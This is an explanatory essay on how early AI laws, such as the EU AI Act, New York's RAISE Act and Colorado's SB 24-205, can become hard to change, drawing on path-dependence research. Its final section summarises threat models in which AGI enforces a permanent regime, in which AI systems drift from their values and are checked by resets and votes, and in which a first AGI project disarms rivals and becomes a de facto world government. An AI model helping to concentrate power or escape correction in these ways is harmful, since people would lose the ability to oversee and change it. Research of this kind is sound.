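# Avoiding premature entrenchment of early AI governance regimes

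## What is premature entrenchment, and what can be frozen by it?

AI governance is the attempt to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. A field's governance regime is the set of laws, treaties, agencies, standards and accepted practices that govern it. Most of AI's binding rules date from 2023 or later, and lawmakers drafted them while the technology was changing faster than they could legislate. A rule that suits the AI of 2024 may be a poor fit for the AI of 2030, and by then it may be hard to remove.

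Entrenchment is the process by which a rule or institution becomes hard to change. It is premature when it happens before anyone knows enough to judge whether the rule is right. The worry is about early rules that become entrenched, and not all do. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

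Some of the difficulty of changing a regime is legal, and a lawyer can identify it by reading the governing document. An amendment to the US Constitution needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then ratification by three-quarters of the states. Many treaties require their parties to ratify an amendment much as they ratified the original text, so a few reluctant governments can hold up a correction that everyone else wants.

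Practical entrenchment is harder to see, because it consists of the constituencies, sunk costs and habits that build up around a rule. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, but the state already has an office to run it and a portal where developers register. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new research centre, with $55 million in funding, that will help review companies' safety documents. The state legislature could still repeal the Act by an ordinary vote, but officials, researchers and compliance staff now have work that depends on it, and their number will grow.

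Entrenchment can take the form of path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, so the order of events shapes the outcome. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, traces the internet's present shape to early decisions about protocols such as TCP/IP and laws such as Section 230, the American statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Replacing either is possible but would be very expensive. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which a state of affairs persists indefinitely or nearly so.

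### Four things an early regime can freeze

The first thing that can be frozen is a **technical paradigm**, a picture of what AI is and how it improves. The RAISE Act defines frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, by a compute threshold of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, has the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* summarises a draft Chinese export-control list that uses this threshold as one of its tests, but would also cover models based on their number of parameters or their place on a leaderboard. A threshold based only on compute works as long as dangerous ability comes from very large training runs. If engineers learn to get the same ability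 from smaller runs, the rule will miss models it was meant to cover.

A regime can also lock in a **theory of risk**. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares American and European rules for frontier models up to June 2026. It found that the US state bills define "catastrophic" as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The dangers they list are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes that AI commits with little human control and, in most bills, loss of control over AI. The European Union adds large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. An agency with the American list will hire people who know about pathogens and malware. If the worst harm turns out to be a slow erosion of public debate, that agency will have few staff who can recognise it.

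Early rules can also freeze the position of **incumbents**, the firms or states that already lead when lawmakers write the rule. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly called in 2023 for governments to license powerful frontier models. If a licence requires expensive tests, the leading companies spend the smallest share of their revenue on them. This does not show that OpenAI wanted protection from rivals, but the incentive exists. Schiff (2026) notes in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* that private firms have natural reasons to seek favourable rules and to secure their head start against new entrants.

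The last thing that can be frozen is an **ideology**. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of civic virtues. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) lists strict content controls among the burdens on the country's AI companies. Developers under such a rule build the required values into training data and filters, and a large part of the population then gets its answers from the resulting models.

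One provision can freeze several of these things at once. For instance, a licensing requirement that applies above a compute threshold freezes a particular technical understanding of AI, and may also freeze the set of firms that can afford the licence.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can steer it cheaply because few people depend on it and little money has gone into it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. The harm becomes clear only after the technology has spread. By then, industries and daily routines rely on it, so controlling it is slow and expensive.

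The EU's AI Act is close to a textbook case of premature entrenchment. European officials had worked on AI for years when ChatGPT made generative AI popular in late 2022, but according to Schiff, the change largely blindsided them. They hurried to adapt the draft. Schiff expects major updates to be harder now that the Act is law, though the EU did amend it in July 2026, mostly to postpone duties and add prohibitions.

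Premature entrenchment extends Collingridge's dilemma from technologies to rules, which can also become hard to change. A government that acts early, while it can still influence a technology, writes the rule when it knows least. If that rule then becomes difficult to change, both the technology and the law will be fixed by the time better knowledge is available. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose errors people can detect and correct easily, and economists have a way to value that preference.

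### What it is worth to be able to revise

Option value is the gain from being able to change a decision after learning more. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of fitting the technology it governs. It is worth 100 if it fits and 20 if it does not. If nobody can change it later, its expected value is:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68

Now suppose that lawmakers can correct a misfit at a cost of 10. In the bad case they pay the 10 and end up with a rule worth 100, for a net 90:

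0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96

Revisability is therefore worth 28, which is the chance of a misfit (0.4) times the net gain from correcting it (80 − 10 = 70).

The value of being able to revise a rule depends partly on how likely the rule is to be a misfit. If that chance were 5% instead of 40%, revisability would be worth only 3.5. A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material plausibly carries a similarly low risk, so little would be lost by making it permanent. The value also depends on how hard the rule is to correct. As more groups gain a stake in keeping a rule, the burden of correcting it rises from 10, and at 80 the option to revise is worth nothing, even though the legal power to amend remains. These figures also assume that lawmakers will notice a misfit. If they would notice it only half the time, the value of the revisable rule falls from 96 to 82, and the option value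 halves to 14.

Finally, the example assumes that revising a rule does not weaken compliance. This is a strong assumption because firms and states may invest less in obeying a rule they expect to change, and a large enough drop in compliance would cancel the 28.

### Why the long run raises the stakes

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of the present. Longtermists have reason to care about option value, the value of keeping future choices open, because a mistaken rule does more damage the longer it lasts. If it lasts for centuries, the damage may be far greater than anything the rule was meant to prevent, and most of it will fall on people who never had a say in the rule.

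*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* connects this to AI. Its central forecast is that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Decisions that are hard to reverse would then come in quick succession, leaving institutions no time to learn by trial and error as they normally do. The paper's example is a world government that major powers set up in a hurry to manage the new technologies. Because this government would have no rival states and would have AI to help preserve it, its constitution could last for an extremely long time.

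The risk of premature entrenchment does not justify doing nothing for now. The same paper urges people to begin work now on institutions for the rights of digital beings and for claims to resources in space. It also argues that some agreements, such as those to share power after very advanced AI arrives, are feasible only beforehand. Waiting can also close options if whoever leads in the meantime writes the rules alone. Much of the urgency depends on the forecast of a compressed century, which is contestable, but the arithmetic in the previous section does not depend on that forecast. A reader who expects slow progress still has reason to give up something for the power to revise, though less reason to fear that a bad rule will last forever.

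### What "premature" has to mean

Lawmakers never know everything about what they regulate, so a law is not premature just because they passed it before they were certain. Without a standard for what counts as premature, people mostly use the word to attack regulation they oppose. Schiff quotes a letter in which industry lobbying groups warned that premature AI legislation would rest on standards that are "overbroad, vague, and impractical", while others in the same debate demand that governments regulate at once. The two sides can keep arguing indefinitely unless they say what would settle the matter.

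A usable standard for judging whether entrenchment is premature states what evidence is needed first, which depends on what might be frozen. For a compute threshold, the question is whether training compute still predicts dangerous ability. For a list of catastrophic risks, it is which harms and near misses have occurred, including those not on the list. For a licence, it is whether a capable newcomer can afford to get one. An official ideology is harder to assess because the test would be whether the people who live under it still endorse it when they are free to hear the alternatives, and a rule that suppresses the alternatives makes that impossible to find out.

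How much one needs to know before making a rule should also depend on how hard the rule will be to undo. A guess can be enough for a one-year pilot but should not be the basis for a treaty without an exit clause. Calendar time is a poor measure of either. Three years would hardly count as entrenchment in most areas of law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected at a December 2026 panel in Washington to a proposed three-year federal override of state AI laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

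### The rules in force in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the current AI laws, though much of it does not yet apply. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and providers of general-purpose models have had to document those models since August 2025 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In November it was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). A ban on "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December (The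 Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, do not apply yet. The amending law of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Legal 500 points out that systems on the market by those dates will generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

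The United States has no federal statute that overrides state AI laws, so states have legislated first. Of the main state laws on frontier models, only California's SB 53 is in force. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which adds independent audits, both take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's replacement law has the same starting date, but a court order currently keeps the state's Attorney General from enforcing it, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states from adding new duties for developers in areas such as incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the bill's Democratic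 co-author was reworking it so that stricter state laws would survive.

China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that China combines content controls and licensing with labelling rules for AI-generated material, and that the authorities enforced the labelling rules more intensively in 2026. Since 16 October, companies have also had to register before exporting any of 40 technologies on a draft list, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for requiring registration at the draft stage, and interprets the requirement as a way for Beijing to collect data before deciding what to license.

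Voluntary commitments supplement these laws. Twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and a US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. In September 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined a White House accord on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the accord's first deadlines: an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The accord has no legal force, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the US government is considering whether to make it binding.

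## How do early rules become hard to change, and have early AI rules stuck?

Most AI rules in force in December 2026 are too new to show whether early rules become hard to change. There is more evidence from older institutions, where political scientists and economists have identified several mechanisms that make a rule hard to abandon. These mechanisms give some idea of what to look for in AI.

### Increasing returns

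In a process with increasing returns, each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied this idea from economics to political institutions and illustrated it with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, a red draw raises that chance only from 50% to about 50.5%. The mix of colours eventually settles, but nobody can predict the result at the start, and the early draws affect it most.

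Pierson takes from the economist W. Brian Arthur four conditions that produce this pattern, and AI regulation has a counterpart for each. Set-up costs are high, so an agency that has built an incident database can add another company cheaply, while a rival scheme would have to start from nothing. Officials and companies also learn by doing, so they get better at working with the existing rule. Coordination matters because a definition is more useful to a company when its customers, insurers and foreign regulators use the same one. Finally, companies prepare for the regime they expect to win, which makes that regime more likely to win. Expectations can also weaken a rule, since companies that expect a repeal will delay their preparations and have less to lose when the rule is repealed.

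Political authority adds a source of increasing returns that technology markets lack. Pierson points out that a group that gains the power to make rules can use it to write more rules that strengthen its own position. A slight early advantage can grow into a large one without open conflict.

### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a rule can change. Suppose each veto player has a 70% chance of accepting a given correction, independently of the others. An ordinary US federal statute needs the House, the Senate and usually the president, so a correction that needs all three has a 34% chance (0.7³). If 27 governments must all agree to amend a treaty, the chance is only 25% even when each is 95% likely to agree. These figures overstate the difficulty because parties and allies tend to move together, but they illustrate how quickly it grows with the number of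 vetoes.

Politicians create some of these obstacles on purpose. Pierson cites the political scientist Terry Moe, who argued that a government expecting to lose power may design an agency that its rivals cannot easily redirect, even if this means the government cannot control the agency either.

Veto players protect the status quo, so they can block new laws as well as the repeal of bad ones. So far, they have mostly kept AI laws from passing. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a demanding bill on frontier models, in September 2024. Canada's federal AI bill died in January 2025 when parliament was prorogued, according to *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out* (Loring and Ramsden, 2026).

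### Compliance costs and the professions around a rule

The money companies have spent on obeying a rule affects later decisions because it keeps yielding benefits for as long as the rule lasts. Pierson therefore thinks it is misleading to call this spending a sunk cost, as people often do, since economists use that term for past spending that should not affect later decisions.

Suppose a company has spent $10 million on systems to comply with an old rule, and those systems cost $1 million a year to run. A better rule would cost $6 million to adopt and $500,000 a year to run. A company starting from scratch would prefer the better rule because it costs less to adopt and to run. But the company that has already complied would need twelve years of savings to recover the $6 million, so it has a reason to defend the old rule, even if it originally opposed it.

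People may be harder to move to a new regime than systems are. Auditors, compliance officers and specialist lawyers spend years learning a regime, and they lose part of that investment if legislators replace it. Pierson notes that institutions encourage people to acquire specialised skills, relationships and even identities, which make the existing arrangement more attractive than any alternative. He also reports work by Theda Skocpol, who tracked large American voluntary associations from the 1830s onwards. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 kept a membership of at least 1% of the population (0.5% for single-sex groups) for five decades or more. These were membership groups, not professions, so the evidence is indirect, but it shows that organisations can long outlast the conditions that produced them.

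AI governance is beginning to develop such a profession. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI systems, and companies can pay an outside body to certify that they meet it. Loring and Ramsden, lawyers at the American firm Jones Walker, advise companies to build their programmes around standards like this because the standards will outlast individual laws. That may well be good advice, but it also directs money to certifiers and lawyers, who then have a reason to want the standards to continue.

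### Copying by other jurisdictions

Governments that need a rule quickly often borrow one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. Loring and Ramsden report that within 18 months it had appeared in executive orders, state legislation and requirements for federal contractors. Compute thresholds spread similarly. CSIS found that Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, inspired the high thresholds in US state bills.

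A rule is harder to correct once other governments have copied it, because the government that wrote it can repeal only its own version. Each copy also gives companies another reason to organise their work around the original definitions. But governments copy each other's retreats from regulation too. Loring and Ramsden argue that other jurisdictions became more wary of regulating alone after they watched the EU struggle to implement its AI Act while American companies with no equivalent duties continued to grow.

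### Does path dependence preserve bad outcomes?

All these mechanisms explain why a rule might persist, but economists have argued over whether they preserve *inferior* rules, using the typewriter keyboard as their main example.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) is the classic account of how an early choice can become permanent. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arrived at something close to the QWERTY layout while rearranging keys to stop his typewriter's typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs were appearing that had no typebars and so no need for the layout. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

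David's explanation centres on touch typing, which developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so manufacturers adopted the one typists already knew. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence that it was the wrong system included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

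Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a magazine version of their case, criticizes the Navy study. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours and improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others retrained on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak group's first and last test scores, while it compared the QWERTY group's average on the first four tests with its average on the last four. Averaging the early tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. There was also testimony that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself.

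These criticisms damage the claim that typists are stuck with a much worse keyboard, but they do less damage to David's account of why the industry converged on one layout. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds that, given the resources its designers had in 1873, QWERTY was about as close as they could have come to the best solution for a serious but temporary problem. This finding doesn't fully support either side. An early AI rule could similarly be a good answer to the problem of its day and then outlive that problem.

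The dispute is also about what counts as a bad outcome. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, separate three claims that people tend to conflate. An early choice may persist and do no harm, it may persist and prove regrettable though nobody could have known this at the time, or it may persist even though people could have recognised and achieved something better. They regard only the last as a real failure, and expect it to be rare in markets because anyone who sees a better alternative can usually profit by supplying it.

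Premature entrenchment usually involves a choice that looked reasonable and turned out badly. Legislators may not deserve criticism for the choice itself, but making it needlessly hard to undo is an avoidable mistake. Although they cannot know which of their rules will turn out to be wrong, they know that some will, and they can decide at the outset how easily their successors can correct them.

Pierson also doubts that the market's remedies are available in politics. Nobody can patent a better regulator or raise venture capital to build one, and a poorly performing agency does not lose customers to a competitor. It is often hard to tell whether a policy has worked. A politician facing an election in two years will bear the burden of changing course, while the benefits may arrive under a successor. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that less is known about path dependence outside markets,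 so their defence of QWERTY is little reassurance about statutes.

Courts add another source of persistence. Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, observes that under a system of precedent, each decision makes a similar one more likely next time. She suggests that courts consider relaxing the doctrine where following past decisions is especially harmful. Roe (1996), in *Chaos and Evolution in Law and Economics*, argues that very inefficient legal arrangements tend to die out, but that which of the tolerable ones survive depends partly on chance initial conditions. If he is right, a mediocre AI law is a greater long-term worry than a disastrous one, because it could stay tolerable enough to last for decades.

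Governments can escape lock-in in a way markets cannot, by ordering everyone to switch at once. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a contest between incompatible railway track widths. Pierson cites Britain's move to metric units but warns against making too much of it, because the main difficulty was getting people to change at the same time and the cost of changing was fairly low. An AI regime with an established agency, trained auditors and foreign copies would be more expensive to replace.

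### Section 230, an early internet rule that lasted

The US Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in February 1996, when the commercial web was only a few years old. Section 230 of the Act shields websites from liability for their users' posts. The Act's restrictions on indecent material online got more attention at the time, but a lower court blocked their enforcement within months, and the Supreme Court struck down their main provisions in June 1997.

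Section 230 then became much harder to change. In November 1997 a federal appeals court interpreted it broadly in *Zeran v. America Online*, and other courts followed. Review sites, social networks and video platforms built businesses that depended on the immunity. Congress made an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, but broader reform has repeatedly failed, although Donald Trump and Joe Biden have both called for repeal. In 2023 the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about whether the immunity covers recommendation algorithms, but decided it without answering that question. In 2024 the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the responsible House committee proposed ending Section 230 on 31 December 2025, but the immunity is still law after that date.

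Section 230 shows that a rule from a technology's early years can remain in force after the technology has changed greatly. Many people think it is a good rule, so its survival does not prove that bad rules last. Whether it covers generative AI is still unsettled, because the immunity applies to information that someone else has provided, and a chatbot composes its own answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have said they do not think it protects such output.

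### What has happened to early AI rules

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House then issued new guidance on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. Loring and Ramsden describe this as a move away from centralised oversight focused on rights and safety, and towards innovation.

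Some of what had developed around the order survived, specifically the parts that state legislators had copied or that companies were working with. The 10²⁶ threshold remains in state law. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in the same week as the order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS reports that the renamed body has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as well as existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

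Colorado replaced **SB 24-205** before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 and immediately asked the legislature to revise it. It required those who build or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the systems' impact and run formal risk-management programmes. Several attempts to amend it failed, and legislators then used a special session to delay its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026.

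According to Loring and Ramsden, the draft that a state working group had published in March removed the old law's duty of care, impact assessments, risk-management programmes and requirement to report discrimination to the Attorney General. It kept people's rights to be told when an automated system was involved in an important decision about them and to ask for meaningful human review. But its definition was broader than the old law's and also covered many ordinary tools for scoring, ranking and screening people.

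**The EU's AI Act** changed the least. The EU kept the Act's classification of systems by risk, its bans and its duties for general-purpose models, but delayed its duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that these duties start once technical standards, which were not ready, became available, or by fixed dates at the latest. The proposal also reduced some documentation and registration requirements. The Digital Omnibus, which set the new dates of December 2027 and August 2028, became law days before the original deadline.

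### Are rules fragile first and hard later?

These reversals seem to count against the worry about premature entrenchment. Within three years, governments revoked one early set of rules, replaced another and postponed the most demanding part of a third.

But most of the mechanisms described above need time to work, and in Colorado and Europe they had little. When legislators changed course, companies had not spent years complying with the duties in question, no regulator had enforced them, and the people who might have benefited had not experienced the protection. The executive order had been in force for almost fifteen months, but it was easy to remove because its only veto player was the president, who could revoke it alone. The Communications Decency Act also fits the pattern of entrenchment taking time. The restrictions that courts blocked at the outset disappeared, while the immunity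 that companies came to rely on has lasted thirty years.

So the record is consistent with the view that rules are fragile before they take effect and hard to change afterwards, but does not establish it. The three reversals were not independent, because the American turn against regulation in 2025 contributed to all of them. At least one case is evidence against the view. The AI Act's requirement that companies ensure their staff understand AI had applied since February 2025, yet the Commission proposed to move that responsibility to itself and national governments. That duty was vague and cheap to meet, so perhaps few people had a stake in it.

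California's SB 53 will be a better test of the idea that rules become hard to change once they apply, because it already binds developers. The idea will look weaker if Congress overrides SB 53 as readily as Colorado replaced its own law, and stronger if developers and state officials defend it and a federal law adopts its terms.

The EU's delay is also weaker evidence of flexibility than it seems, because postponing a duty leaves the text in place while the technology moves on. The Commission first proposed the Act's high-risk approach in April 2021, so it will be more than six years old when the duties start to apply in December 2027. Meanwhile, standards bodies will keep writing technical standards for it and companies will keep hiring people to prepare, so set-up costs can accumulate before anyone has seen the rule work.

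### Who decides which rules survive?

Rules that are easy to reverse may be no better than rules that are hard to reverse if organised groups decide which ones are repealed. Pierson notes that a law resembles a public good because its beneficiaries enjoy it whether or not they helped to defend it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. The problem is worse before a law takes effect. A company that will have to pay for impact assessments knows this in advance and can send someone to every hearing, but a job applicant whom the law would have protected from a biased screening tool doesn't yet know that the tool will affect her.

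The American frontier AI bills fit this concern. CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluation of models, but legislators removed this after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. Industry resistance does not always succeed, since Illinois did make outside audits compulsory.

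CSIS interprets this history more favourably, as states testing different approaches and discovering what can work. That may be partly true, and opposition extended beyond the technology industry. In Colorado, the complaints about cost also concerned small businesses and school districts. The federal government also applied pressure. An executive order of December 2025 singled out SB 24-205 as a law that would force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models.

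But Colorado revised its law without ever putting its impact assessments into operation, so nobody found out whether they would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost in practice. The state did learn about readiness. Loring and Ramsden point out that large-scale impact assessments need standards that do not yet fully exist, and that most regulators have not built the means to enforce duties on algorithmic discrimination.

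## Could AI itself make a governance regime permanent?

Entrenchment has so far depended on people, who can sustain a rule for decades but eventually die, change their minds or lose power. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change, and that a regime could then last as long as civilisation does.

### Why past regimes ended

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument. Part of the paper examines why governments that hoped to last did not.

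One reason regimes change is that founders die and their successors want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Ageing may matter less for how long individual rulers last. An analysis by Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

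Founders can leave written instructions, but later readers have to apply them to situations the founders never considered. While they are alive, Section 230's two authors can say whether they meant it to cover chatbots, although their opinion does not bind a judge.

Rivals and shocks have ended other regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies invaded. Foreign societies can also weaken a regime without attacking it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. New technology can spread new ideas, as the printing press helped spread Protestantism. A regime's own soldiers can also launch a coup or decline to stop one.

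### How AI could remove these causes

The argument assumes AGI, which Finnveden and colleagues define as AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. This is a demanding definition, but the argument does not assume superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

A lasting regime would have to preserve a detailed specification of its goals. A written constitution records only a little of what its drafters thought. With AGI, the founders could instead store a whole AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with them, and their successors could consult it about new cases. Storing several digital copies would also protect the system from data corruption. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with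 five. Keeping the copies in different parts of the world would protect them from local disasters.

The regime would also need staff who carry out its goals competently and faithfully. Human officials have their own ambitions, but AI systems could replace them in every job the institution depends on. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, a problem known as alignment. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime seeking permanence would face an easier version of this problem. Its AI would need only human-level ability, and it could use slow and expensive safety methods because it could ban competitors that skipped them.

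Perfect storage does not prevent drift, a change over time in what the AI systems are trying to do. A system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns may alter its values. The paper suggests that the institution could frequently reset its systems to a tested state, and have systems that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each a different summary of the situation and take a majority vote. Voting reduces random errors, but it does not help if every copy makes the same mistake.

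Finally, the regime would have to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. It could keep backups around the world, and energy sources that do not depend on sunlight in case dust from an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption blocked the sun for years. It would have enough loyal AI systems to watch anyone who might build weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. They think such a regime could last for at least millions of years, unless it met a more powerful alien civilisation.

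The paper mostly discusses whether permanent institutions would be feasible, and only briefly whether anyone would create them. Finnveden and colleagues regard their arguments about preserving goals and preventing disruption as solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful. They do not claim that permanent institutions would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, or that the far future depends heavily on what people choose now. Present choices might have less effect on the far future if almost nobody would create an institution whose goals they could not later change, or if most people would eventually agree about what is good. The paper also leaves open how much effort stability would take, since it might arise by default in a world with immortal people, mature technology and AI that reliably follows any goal.

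### AI-enforced constitutions and concentrated power

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, goes further and argues that events in the lifetimes of people alive today are reasonably likely to shape the future for as long as civilisation lasts.

MacAskill's central example is a dominant country or alliance that wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution, gives it authority over military and police AI, and stores copies in several places. As newer systems learn and change, the regime reloads the original to check them. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. A single country could do the same within its own borders. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty this way if each could verify that the other's military and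 police AI obeyed it.

A regime could become permanent in stages. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the regime becomes safer as it ages. As a hypothetical example, a regime with a constant 1% risk of collapse each year has about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. Another regime might have a 90% chance of surviving each period, where the first period is ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before. It would have about a 17% chance of surviving seventeen periods, which add up to more than a million years. People disagree about whether AI would let a government keep reducing its risk like this.

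Concentrated power would help make a regime permanent because competition is a major cause of change. A dictator would never have to listen to an opposing argument. MacAskill also expects most future beings to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences. A dictator could then rule a population designed to approve of the regime, with little need for surveillance.

In a summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill writes that he is "not very confident" that these events will occur. But he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI) starting within ten years at over one in three. In the paper itself, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this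 century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement and isn't derived from a model. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho is more cautious in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He explores a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would be very damaging.

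### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

MacAskill's main example starts with a dominant power. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought note by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how such a power might emerge without anyone planning it. They present the note as work in progress and hold its policy conclusions weakly.

The project that builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions the AGI will follow. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would control the AGI and any later systems the project builds. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project could soon have superintelligence while everyone else was far behind. It might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone from catching up. The project would then be a de facto world government, and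 its board would give up power only if it chose to.

This scenario depends on the intelligence explosion being fast, sustained and concentrated. If progress is slow, other countries have time to respond. If it soon levels off, the leading project may not become dominant. If that project relies on outsiders to keep improving its AI, those outsiders have leverage over it. MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody knows how far these conditions will hold, but that the evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. The scenario is therefore worth preparing for, even though this is only weak evidence that it will happen.

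The kind of organisation that builds AGI also matters. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. A government project would have no higher authority over it, but other states could still threaten war, or withhold components needed to make advanced chips, until they got access to the model. An alliance would be harder to pressure because it would have more military power, fewer potential adversaries and perhaps the entire chip supply chain.

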